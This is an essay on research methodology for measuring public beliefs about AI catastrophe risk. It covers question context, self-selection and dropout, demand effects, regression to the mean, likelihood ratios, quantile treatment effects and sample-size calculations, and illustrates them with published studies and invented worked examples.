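Survey questions about autonomous weapons can reasonably include context, because weapons are always used in a particular situation. Without it, a person who has never thought about these weapons may answer by picturing the Terminator, and a realistic situation gives her something better to judge. But the researcher has to choose the situation, and that choice can influence the answer. Mentioning foreign rivals or endangered troops gives people a reason to want the weapons, and a question about a machine that mistakes a wedding for a military convoy would presumably have increased opposition.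 A question without context doesn't favour either side in this way, but it leaves the researcher unsure what people had in mind.

Carpenter's question measured people's initial reaction, and Horowitz's experiments showed how easily giving people a reason could change it. A politician needs to know both to predict how voters will respond to a campaign.

Pollsters face the same choice about how much context to give when they ask about AI catastrophe. The phrase "largely unimpeded" describes conditions that make disaster more likely, while a mention of safety research or new laws would describe conditions that make it less likely. Most people in the CBS News poll thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, so mentioning China might reduce support for a slowdown without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Pollsters could randomly assign respondents to see the question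 alone, with a reason for alarm, or with a reason for reassurance. If the answers barely differed, people's views of AI risk would be firmer than their views of autonomous weapons seem to be.

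## How study design can create or hide an effect

Even with well-worded questions, risk estimates can rise after a film that persuaded nobody, and a study can miss the effect of a film that persuaded many people. The result depends a lot on who answers the questions and what the researcher compares their answers with.

### Who comes and who leaves

Kestin and Soares advertised their Harvard event mainly to the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. Because the audience chose to attend, a rise in their estimates of the risk is a poor predictor of how other people would respond. Self-selection can't by itself cause a rise between two surveys, since the same people answer both, but it can change the size of the rise. People who choose to hear about AI and extinction may be unusually open to the argument, which would make the effect look too large, or they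 may already know most of it, which would make the effect look too small.

If more people sign up for a talk than the room can hold, organisers could draw lots for the seats and survey both groups. Any difference between them would come from the talk or from chance. To learn about people who would never sign up, researchers would have to recruit an audience without naming the subject.

Dropout can also distort a measured effect. Among the 89 people who answered both Harvard surveys, the average estimate rose by 6.4 percentage points. If the 40 who answered only the first survey did not change their minds, the average rise among all 129 was about 4.4 points. For the rise to disappear, those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 points. That seems unlikely, since only six of the 89 lowered theirs.

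Excluding participants after random assignment can also make the groups less similar. Hou and colleagues excluded readers who did badly on a comprehension test, which removed 3 of the 100 readers in the Doomsday group and 38 of the 200 in the group that read the plain text on language models. The remaining plain-text readers had passed what was apparently a harder test, so the two groups were no longer as comparable. The researchers could have avoided this by testing reading ability before they assigned the texts, or checked for it by repeating the analysis with everyone included.

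### Counting only the increases

People often answer the same question differently a few minutes later. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports that about 30% of answers changed within a single survey. Some people had read a persuasive message between the two answers, but in half the cases where the answer changed, the person said their view had stayed about the same.

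The Existential Risk Observatory counted a video or article as having raised a participant's awareness if their estimate of the risk went up, and as having no effect if the estimate stayed the same or fell. Suppose a film has no effect on anyone, but half of the viewers change their answers at random. About half of those changes will be upwards, so this method would count about a quarter of the audience as having become more aware of the risk.

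| 100 viewers (invented) | Rose | Fell | Unchanged | "Awareness raised" | Rises minus falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film with no effect | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 0 |
| Film that raises estimates | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 30 |

A commenter on the Observatory's post objected that the rule ignores falls, and the Observatory replied that the full paper also reports average changes. Random rises and falls cancel out in an average, so ignoring falls can't explain the rise in the average estimate. But it may have inflated the Observatory's finding that awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on what they saw. The Observatory got those figures by applying a similar rule to participants' lists of possible causes of extinction.

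A simple remedy is to subtract the share of people who lowered their estimates from the share who raised them. At Harvard, the difference was 26 percentage points. A control group that sees nothing about AI is better, because it shows how often answers change anyway.

Random variation also causes regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone who usually thinks the risk is about 10% might say 2% on a cheerful day and 18% after reading bad news. If a researcher classes everyone who first said 2% as sceptics, the group's average will probably be higher the next time, even if they watched a nature documentary in between. Estimates from people who started high will tend to fall.

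Regression to the mean tends to raise low first answers and lower high ones. These movements cancel out across a whole audience, so they do not explain the overall rise at Harvard, but they can make it falsely appear that a film works best on sceptics. To avoid this, a researcher could ask everyone twice before the film, use the first answer to sort people into groups, and measure change from the second. Kestin and Soares found that people's starting estimates did not significantly predict whose estimates changed, so the problem was probably small in their study.

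A campaigner who tests ten videos and picks the most persuasive one should expect it to do worse next time, because it probably came first partly by luck.

### What 3,734 to 1 means

Of the 35 people at Harvard whose answers changed, 29 went up and six went down. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this result. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their first hypothesis was that a person who changes her answer is equally likely to raise or lower it. Their second was that 29 out of 35 such people, or about 83%, will raise it:

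(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

Kestin and Soares chose 83% after seeing the results, because it fit them best. A hypothesis chosen this way always fits at least as well as an even split, so their ratio could never have counted against an effect.

A stricter test treats every possible upward share, from 0 to 1, as equally likely beforehand. It then averages how well all of those shares predict the data:

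∫₀¹ p²⁹(1 − p)⁶ dp ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 590

The table applies both methods to the whole audience, to two groups within it, and to an invented result that is close to an even split.

| Changed answers | Best-fitting share | All shares equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Whole audience: 29 up, 6 down | 3,734 to 1 | 590 to 1 |
| People who knew a little: 9 up, 0 down | 512 to 1 | 51 to 1 |
| Self-described experts: 0 up, 2 down | 4 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
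| Invented: 20 up, 15 down | 1.4 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |

In the last row, the first method slightly favours an effect, while the second favours no effect by about three to one. The experts' 4 to 1 is also less impressive than it sounds, because two coin tosses match half the time.

A ratio of 590 to 1 is still strong evidence that answers tended to rise, but not of why they rose. Answers should rise more often than they fall if Soares's arguments convinced people, if people wanted to be polite to him, or if an hour of thinking about extinction put them in a darker mood. These explanations predict the result about equally well, so the counts of 29 rises and six falls can't distinguish between them.

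### How large demand effects usually are

Psychologists have worried since the 1960s about demand effects, in which participants guess what a study is testing and change their answers to fit. In a randomised experiment, demand effects don't bias the measured difference between groups if they shift both groups' answers equally, because the shift cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. They create a false effect when the two groups make different guesses about what the study is testing.

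De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) illustrate how participants' guesses about what a researcher wants can create an effect. Their example is a woman whose own preference is always to give a stranger $4 out of $10. In one version of the experiment she thinks the researcher wants generosity, so she gives $5. In another she thinks the researcher wants selfishness, so she gives nothing. The researcher finds a $5 difference that has nothing to do with her own preferences. A before-and-after study without a control group is more vulnerable to this problem because it has no second group's results to subtract.

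The fear that participants will give the answers researchers want may be exaggerated, at least for online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. The effects were no larger among those who knew. A 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis increased one effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, but made no difference in samples from a survey company.

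Mummolo and Peterson also considered people who work out the hypothesis without help. On their most pessimistic reading, such people would inflate a typical effect from 18 percentage points to 21. When they subtracted three points from each of 40 published effects, only two lost statistical significance.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* bases the finding in its title on 2,254 people. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and judge that good study design is normally enough to deal with these effects. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to distort four standard results by openly asking one group for higher answers and the other for lower ones. They could not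 eliminate or reverse any real effect, but in their larger online samples they did create a false difference where the true one was zero.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants explicit cues about the results they expected. The cues moved answers in the expected direction by 0.21 standard deviations on average. In a new study, the effect could plausibly range from 0.89 standard deviations in the expected direction to 0.46 in the opposite direction, so such demand effects can hide a real change as well as create an apparent one.

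An error of 0.21 standard deviations would matter little for a large effect, but it is about two-thirds of the average effect of vividness on attitudes that Blondé and Girandola found. Mummolo and Peterson make an exception for research on very small effects, and that exception covers much of the research on vivid warnings about AI.

### Putting limits on a demand effect

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose a way to measure how much participants' wish to please the researcher affects their answers. The researcher pushes some participants towards higher answers and others towards lower ones. If the push is at least as strong as any hints already in the experiment, the answer people would give without any wish to please lies between the two groups' answers.

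In a hypothetical study, a researcher shows people either a film about AI or an unrelated film, then asks for their p(doom). Before the question, some people read that the researcher expects low answers, and others read that the researcher expects high ones.

| Average p(doom) | Told "we expect low answers" | Told nothing | Told "we expect high answers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated film | 13% | 15% | 16% |
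| AI film | 20% | 23% | 25% |

The ordinary comparison gives an effect of 8 points (23 − 15). The smallest effect consistent with the table is 4 points (20 − 16), and the largest is 12 (25 − 13). Since even the smallest effect is above zero, a demand effect can't account for the whole difference.

Participants' answers shift more when researchers press harder for a particular response. In the 2017 version of their paper, de Quidt and colleagues told some participants "you will do us a favor" by choosing a higher answer, and told others the same about a lower one. The two groups' answers differed by about 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, depending on the task. When the researchers only said what they expected, the difference was about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. The published version gives an average of 0.13 for this weaker hint and concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest.

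### From online surveys to a live talk

These findings probably don't apply to a talk by an advocate. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from cues that researchers give in person, so one would least expect them in automated online studies. De Quidt and colleagues likewise say that the limits they estimated online might be too narrow for face-to-face settings.

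Attention is another difference. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, only a third of the people who received no hint could pick the hypothesis from a list, and stating it raised that share by just 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys. A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays an objection from a researcher named Sood that demand effects failed to appear because participants weren't paying attention. At Harvard, by contrast, people could not have missed what the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hoped they would believe.

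Inattention can't be the whole explanation. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers had evidently understood the hypothesis, because they produced the expected results when offered money, but they didn't bother without it. So even people who know what a researcher wants need a reason to provide it. Spending an hour in a room with a likeable speaker may give them one, but the Harvard survey was anonymous, and some people resist a sales pitch.

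The online research suggests that politeness is unlikely to produce a very large change in estimates. But estimates at Harvard changed by only 6.4 points, and if the three-point bias in Mummolo and Peterson's pessimistic case applied there, it would account for almost half of the change.

The method of de Quidt and colleagues would probably fail at a talk. One line on a phone saying "we expect low answers" is a much weaker signal than an hour of argument for high ones. People who read it might still feel pressure to give high answers, which would make the lower limit too high.

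A better check is to measure something people are less likely to adjust on purpose. Hou and colleagues asked participants to describe a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and counted how often they used human-like terms for the chatbot. The count rose among people who had read the Doomsday packet. Few of them would have guessed the task's purpose, so this result is harder to explain as politeness. However, the task measured how they wrote about AI, not how dangerous they thought it was.

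### Asking the same people twice, and asking too soon

Researchers disagree about whether surveying people before an experiment distorts the answers they give after it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in 2021 that a first survey made no difference to the effects they measured. Jordan and colleagues then ran six experiments on three samples, 13,163 people in all, and found that a first survey shrank the measured effect by 20% on average. This may be because people stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

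They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the first answer accounts for much of the random variation between people. Asking twice roughly halved the standard error, a measure of how far a result is likely to be off by chance. An effect that is 20% smaller but measured twice as precisely is easier to detect.

Those experiments were randomised, but in a study without a control group, a first survey could also create an effect. A person who has never considered extinction from AI may start to think about it when she reads the question, and her estimate may rise before the speaker begins. To check this, researchers could give the first survey to a random half of the audience and the second to everyone. Kestin and Soares could already run a rough version of this test, since 24 people answered only their second survey. But those 24 were not a random sample, and some may have arrived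 late.

Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues, both questioned people right after the material, when any fear or vivid image was still fresh. This timing usually makes an effect look larger than it will be a month later, though it would miss an effect that grows with time. However, more participants drop out of later surveys. One compromise is to question a random half of the audience immediately and the other half after a month, so that no one has to answer a third survey.

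### When more than vividness differs

Researchers can't tell whether vividness caused a change in belief if the vivid material also contains different information. Hou and colleagues took their Doomsday excerpts and neutral texts from different articles on different subjects, so the change in readers' views could have come from the facts, the prominence of the people quoted, or the frightening tone.

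A study can misjudge the effect of vividness if its vivid and plain texts also differ in content. This error tends to exaggerate the effect, because frightening material often contains alarming facts as well, but it can understate the effect if a writer cuts an argument to make room for a scene. Before the experiment, a separate group of readers could rate both versions for credibility and vividness. Afterwards, a short quiz would show whether people who saw the vivid version had learned more from it. Researchers should also use several pairs of texts, so that one unusually good or bad text does not decide the result.

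### Errors that hide real effects

**Coarse scales** can hide real changes. At Harvard, someone who moved from 41% to 59% would have chosen "40–60%" both times and counted as unchanged. Someone who moved from 39% to 41% would have counted as rising 20 points, because Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range. These errors partly cancel in the average, but the 54 people recorded as unchanged may include some who did change their minds. Asking people to enter an exact number would reveal those changes.

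**Answers that start near the top of a scale** have little room to rise, which can make a large effect look small. At the Harvard event, the share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Only the other 27% could have moved up to "strongly agree", so the 12-point rise is equivalent to nearly half of them doing so. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions on which most people start near the middle.

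**Small samples** can make a study miss an effect or exaggerate it. Suppose a film raises estimates by three points and the study's standard error is also three points. The result will be statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least about six points. Most such studies would find no significant effect, and any that found a significant rise would report at least about twice the true effect. If journals mostly publish the significant results, readers will greatly overestimate the film's effect. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers need about 1,000 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations reliably if they ask each person only once, and 200 to 600 if they ask twice.

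**Inattentive participants** also shrink the measured effect. If a third of the people assigned to an article don't read it, and it has no effect on them, the average effect will be a third smaller than among people who did read it. Attention checks help, but researchers should run them before the article so that the checks remove similar people from every group.

**Prior exposure** is a growing problem for research on AI. A control group is supposed to show what people believe without the message, but by late September 2026 most Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. An experimenter who shows half the participants a film about AI and the other half a nature documentary would measure only the effect of one more warning. If the two groups gave the same estimates of the risk, the film might be unpersuasive, or the news might already have convinced everyone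 it could. To tell which, researchers should start by asking participants what they have already seen and heard about the risk, and analyze separately those for whom the idea is new.

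## Whether average beliefs or extreme beliefs move more

People who say that vivid material produces extreme beliefs may mean either of two effects, which can occur separately. One is that a few viewers come away with very high estimates of the risk while most hardly change theirs. The other is that a viewer gives more probability to extinction while expecting much the same from AI overall.

### A hundred viewers at 10%

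Suppose 100 people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and then watch a film. Their mean estimate rises to 16% whether all of them move to 16% or ten move to 70% and the other 90 stay at 10%, since (90 × 10 + 10 × 70) / 100 = 16.

| Measure | All 100 rise to 16% | Ten rise to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean | +6 points | +6 points |
| Change in median | +6 points | 0 |
| Share above 50% | Stays at 0% | Rises from 0% to 10% |
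| Change at the 95th percentile | +6 points | +60 points |

A campaigner who needs a majority in a referendum would prefer the first result, while one looking for a few committed volunteers might prefer the second. A few people can also become much more alarmed even when the average falls. This could have happened with *The Day After Tomorrow*, whose viewers rated climate change slightly less likely on average.

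In a randomised experiment, the change in mean is the average estimate among people who saw the film minus the average in the control group. The change in threshold share is the same subtraction for the fraction of people whose estimates are above a chosen level, such as 50%.

The measured change in extreme beliefs depends heavily on the level chosen as the cutoff. If everyone's estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 16%, the share of people above 50% doesn't change, but the share above 15% rises from zero to 100%. A researcher who tries several cutoffs and reports the most striking result can make almost any film appear to have a large effect, so it is best to choose the cutoff before collecting the data.

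It also matters whether the share includes people who answered exactly at the level, because people tend to give round numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports in its text that up to 51.4% of researchers gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but a chart caption says "10% or higher". The caption must be right, because if more than half had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too, and it was no higher than 10% on any version of the question.

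The quantile treatment effect avoids having to choose a level. A quantile, Q(q), is the estimate that a fraction q of the group does not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median and Q(0.95) is the 95th percentile. The effect at each point is the difference between the two groups:

Q_treated(q) − Q_control(q)

A researcher can calculate this for every q to see whether the film changed the bottom, middle or top of the distribution. If all 100 viewers raise their estimates from 10% to 16%, the effect is 6 points at every q. If only ten viewers raise theirs, from 10% to 70%, the effect is 60 points in the top tenth of the distribution and zero below it.

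However, the quantile treatment effect does not show which individuals moved. Suppose a film alarms one viewer, who goes from 5% to 70%, and reassures another, who goes from 70% to 5%. The audience gives the same set of answers as before, so the effect is zero at every quantile even though two people changed their minds.

A large effect is ambiguous too. If the 95th percentile is 60% in the control group and 80% among viewers, the film may have made the most worried people more worried, or it may have made some relaxed people more worried than everyone else. A researcher can rule out the second explanation only by assuming that the film doesn't change how people rank by worry. That assumption may well be wrong for a frightening film, especially if only some viewers become absorbed in it.

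To see who moved as well, researchers would have to question everyone before assigning the film at random.

### What the published distributions show

At the Harvard book event, the mean rose by 6.4 points, and the median rose by one range, or 20 points measured between midpoints. The share of people at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%. The size of the change looks quite different depending on which of these measures is used.

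The 20-point jump in the median is the least reliable of these figures, because one more person answering above 60% could have caused it. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order. It was in the 40–60% range before the event, so at most 44 people had chosen a higher range, and at least 45 had afterwards.

The share of people who met the 40% threshold doesn't capture most of the movement. The number who met it rose from 51 to 58. Only six people lowered their answers, so at most 13 of the 29 who raised theirs (the net gain of seven plus six) can have crossed the threshold. The other 16 or more stayed on the same side. A 40% threshold is also a poor measure of extreme beliefs in this audience, whose median was already around 50%. The share choosing "above 95% (near certain)" would be a better one.

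The figures that Kestin and Soares report allow a rough check on whether the rise was broad or narrow. A mean rise of 6.4 points among 89 people adds up to about 570 points. The six people who went down must have lost at least 60 points between them, because the closest midpoints are 10 points apart. The 29 people who went up must therefore have gained at least 630 points, an average of about 22 each. About a third of the audience thus went up substantially, which falls between the two versions of the invented example.

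The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys are better for finding extreme answers because participants could enter any percentage. The Observatory's post on the first study shows the distribution in a chart but doesn't give the share of answers beyond any threshold. The Observatory did offer the raw data to a reader who asked about medians.

The follow-up with seven media items is more informative. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the median rose in every group, so a few extreme answers can't explain the whole effect. The median rose least for four items. Two of these, the *Time* essay by Barten and Yampolskiy and the Fox News article, also had the smallest rises in the mean, so only the other two, the CNN item and the Fox News video, look like cases where extreme beliefs became more common.

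The Observatory suggests that people who trusted the channel moved much further than the rest. This is plausible for Fox News, which 55% to 62% of participants trusted to some degree, but it fits CNN less well. More than 80% of participants trusted CNN, so if trust were the reason, most of the group, and therefore the median, should have moved.

A median that barely moves doesn't prove that the change was mainly in extreme beliefs. If many people answer exactly 10%, the median can stay at 10% while quite a few of them move to 15% or 20%. In a group of 50, one or two people can also determine whether the median jumps or stays the same.

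### Experiments with open data

The best evidence on this question may already exist in data that nobody has analysed for it. Hoes and Gilardi report an average increase of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, which could mean that many readers moved up one step or that seven in every hundred went from 1 to 5. They have put their data in a public archive, so anyone could compare how many people chose each rating after reading about catastrophe and after reading nothing.

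Such an analysis would be most useful for the question about likelihood within ten years, but even that scale is coarse. Someone whose estimate rises from one in a million to 2% might choose 1 both times.

The data behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* could similarly show whether stories about one victim made a few readers very concerned or many readers slightly more concerned.

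Experiments on a different subject may indicate what a reanalysis would find. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans write a story about their own lives with an AI system, which supplied concrete details based on their circumstances. In one experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment because of cuts to research training, and in another it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups read an expert's story or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

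Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer to participants' own lives than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Ashkinaze and colleagues then calculated quantile treatment effects, which were generally largest at the lower quantiles. Writing a story mainly reduced the number of people who felt the issue had very little to do with them, and changed the top of the distribution less.

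This result counts against the idea that vivid material mostly creates a few extreme believers. But the analysis was exploratory, and it measured how close a risk felt, not how probable it seemed. People who already felt very close to the issue also started near the top of the scale, so their scores had little room to rise. In the first experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer rather than a delayed appointment, so not all of the difference comes from making the story personal.

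People who see no risk at all may still deserve more attention in research on AI. Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% of Americans would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. If a film convinced all of them that the chance was 5%, they would no longer regard the danger as impossible, which would be an important change. Yet the national mean would rise by only 0.65 percentage points (13% × 5), and the median of 15% wouldn't move. Researchers could detect the change by measuring the share of people above zero instead of the share above 50%.

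People can also move from one large group to another without adopting extreme beliefs. In Ovi and colleagues' survey of engineering students, 44% belonged to the cluster around 21% and 56% to the one around 61%. If a film moved one student in ten from 21% to 61%, the mean would rise by four points, but those students would only have joined the majority.

It is less certain that the students form two groups. Ovi and colleagues checked for two peaks with a test of kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies far from its centre, but a roughly even spread of answers from 0 to 100 would also give an unusual result. The students had not watched or read anything immediately before the survey, so it shows only what a starting distribution can look like.

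### When one person gives more weight to extinction

A single p(doom) estimate can't show whether someone has come to see extreme outcomes as more likely while her general view of AI has stayed the same. To find out, researchers also have to ask about good and middling outcomes.

AI researchers have been asked several times to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the wording of the question from 2016 and 2019. The five options ranged from "extremely good (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing)", scored 2, to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", scored −2.

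The table shows how a film might change one person's answers. The numbers are invented.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| On balance good | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 25% | 15% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | −2 | 5% | 10% |

Her probability of an extremely bad outcome has doubled, but her average score is still 0.5. She has become more convinced that AI's effects will be either very good or very bad. A film like *The AI Doc*, which includes warnings of extinction and hopes for medicine, could plausibly have this effect.

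Her average is the same only because extinction is scored as −2, twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance. If extinction were scored as −100, her average would fall from −4.4 to −9.3. Researchers should therefore not rely on the average score alone to judge whether someone's overall expectations of AI have stayed much the same. The median outcome is a safer measure, and hers is "on balance good" both before and after.

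People can be optimistic or pessimistic about AI overall and still think the opposite extreme is possible. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

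Whole groups can differ in the same way. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an early survey with the same kind of question. Highly cited AI authors gave 60% to good outcomes in total, and members of a Greek AI association gave 61%. But the highly cited authors gave only 20% to extremely good outcomes, compared with 31% for the association. Asking both groups only whether AI would be good for humanity would have missed this difference.

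The surveys also show that the mean answer can change while the median stays the same. The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 5% again in 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. That drop is too large to be chance, given 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

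The drop in the probability given to extremely bad outcomes is harder to interpret. Warnings about AI became much more prominent over those months, so if publicity simply made extreme outcomes seem more likely, that probability should have risen. The researchers also gave slightly less probability to extremely good outcomes, which may mean they had come to expect a less dramatic future. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that the mean answers to direct questions about extinction or disempowerment had barely changed. Different people answered in the two years, and nobody assigned them to hear warnings or not, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the warnings.

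No published experiment seems to have measured how people spread probability across the full range of AI outcomes after seeing something vivid. The closest match is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast AI's overall impact on society, updating a question from summer 2025. The same panel estimated the risk of catastrophe for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Comparing each person's answers to the two questions over time could show whether estimates of catastrophe move separately from forecasts of overall impact. Showing a vivid film to a random half of the panel would turn this into an experiment.

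Anyone who uses the panel's data needs to distinguish shares of people from probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that the institute then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panelist could be certain that progress will fall halfway between slow and moderate, and so expect the panel to split evenly between the two. Her answer of 50% for "slow" would describe disagreement within the panel, not her own uncertainty.

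The five-outcome question also has weaknesses. A person with no opinion may put 20% in every box, which gives extinction a much higher probability than she would have given it unprompted. Mentioning human extinction as the example of a bad outcome may also remind the control group of the film's subject.

Researchers can instead ask about a quantity, such as the number of people AI will have killed by 2100. They can give several numbers and ask for the chance of exceeding each, or give several probabilities and ask for the matching numbers. Both methods should produce the same distribution, but people aren't that consistent. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers forecast when machines would outperform people at every task. Their forecasts reached a 50% chance in 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities, but in 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked for years.

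Asking people to name a probability can also produce a few enormous answers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which is about machine experience, not catastrophe, the public's answers to one question asking for a year had a median of 2050 and a mean of 2118. An experimenter should at least use the same answer format for viewers and controls, and compare medians as well as means. For very small chances, the choice between percentages and "1 in X" answers could matter even more.

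### How many people a study needs

Suppose 10% of the control group put the risk above 50%, and a film raises that share to 15%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share in the control group and p₂ is the share among viewers. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With shares of 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group.

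| Share above the threshold | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,310 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,830 |

Reporting a threshold share loses information because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer, but it can still be the better way to detect an increase in extreme beliefs. If 5% of viewers jump from 10% to 70%, the mean rises by only three points. With estimates as spread out as those of the engineering students, a researcher would need about 1,370 people per group to detect that rise, twice as many as to detect the change in the threshold share. If everyone's estimate rises slightly, the mean is usually the better measure because few people will cross the threshold.

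Most studies so far have far too few participants to detect a modest rise in the share of people with extreme beliefs. In the Observatory's groups of 50, a rise from 10% to 15% would have meant only two or three more people. Even the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, with about 300 people in each group, could reliably have detected only a rise from 10% to about 18% or more.

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are large enough to measure changes in extreme beliefs. If the four groups were equal in size, the first study had about 750 people in each and the third had 1,200. With 1,200 people per group, a rise from 10% to just under 14% in the share choosing the highest ratings would probably be detectable.
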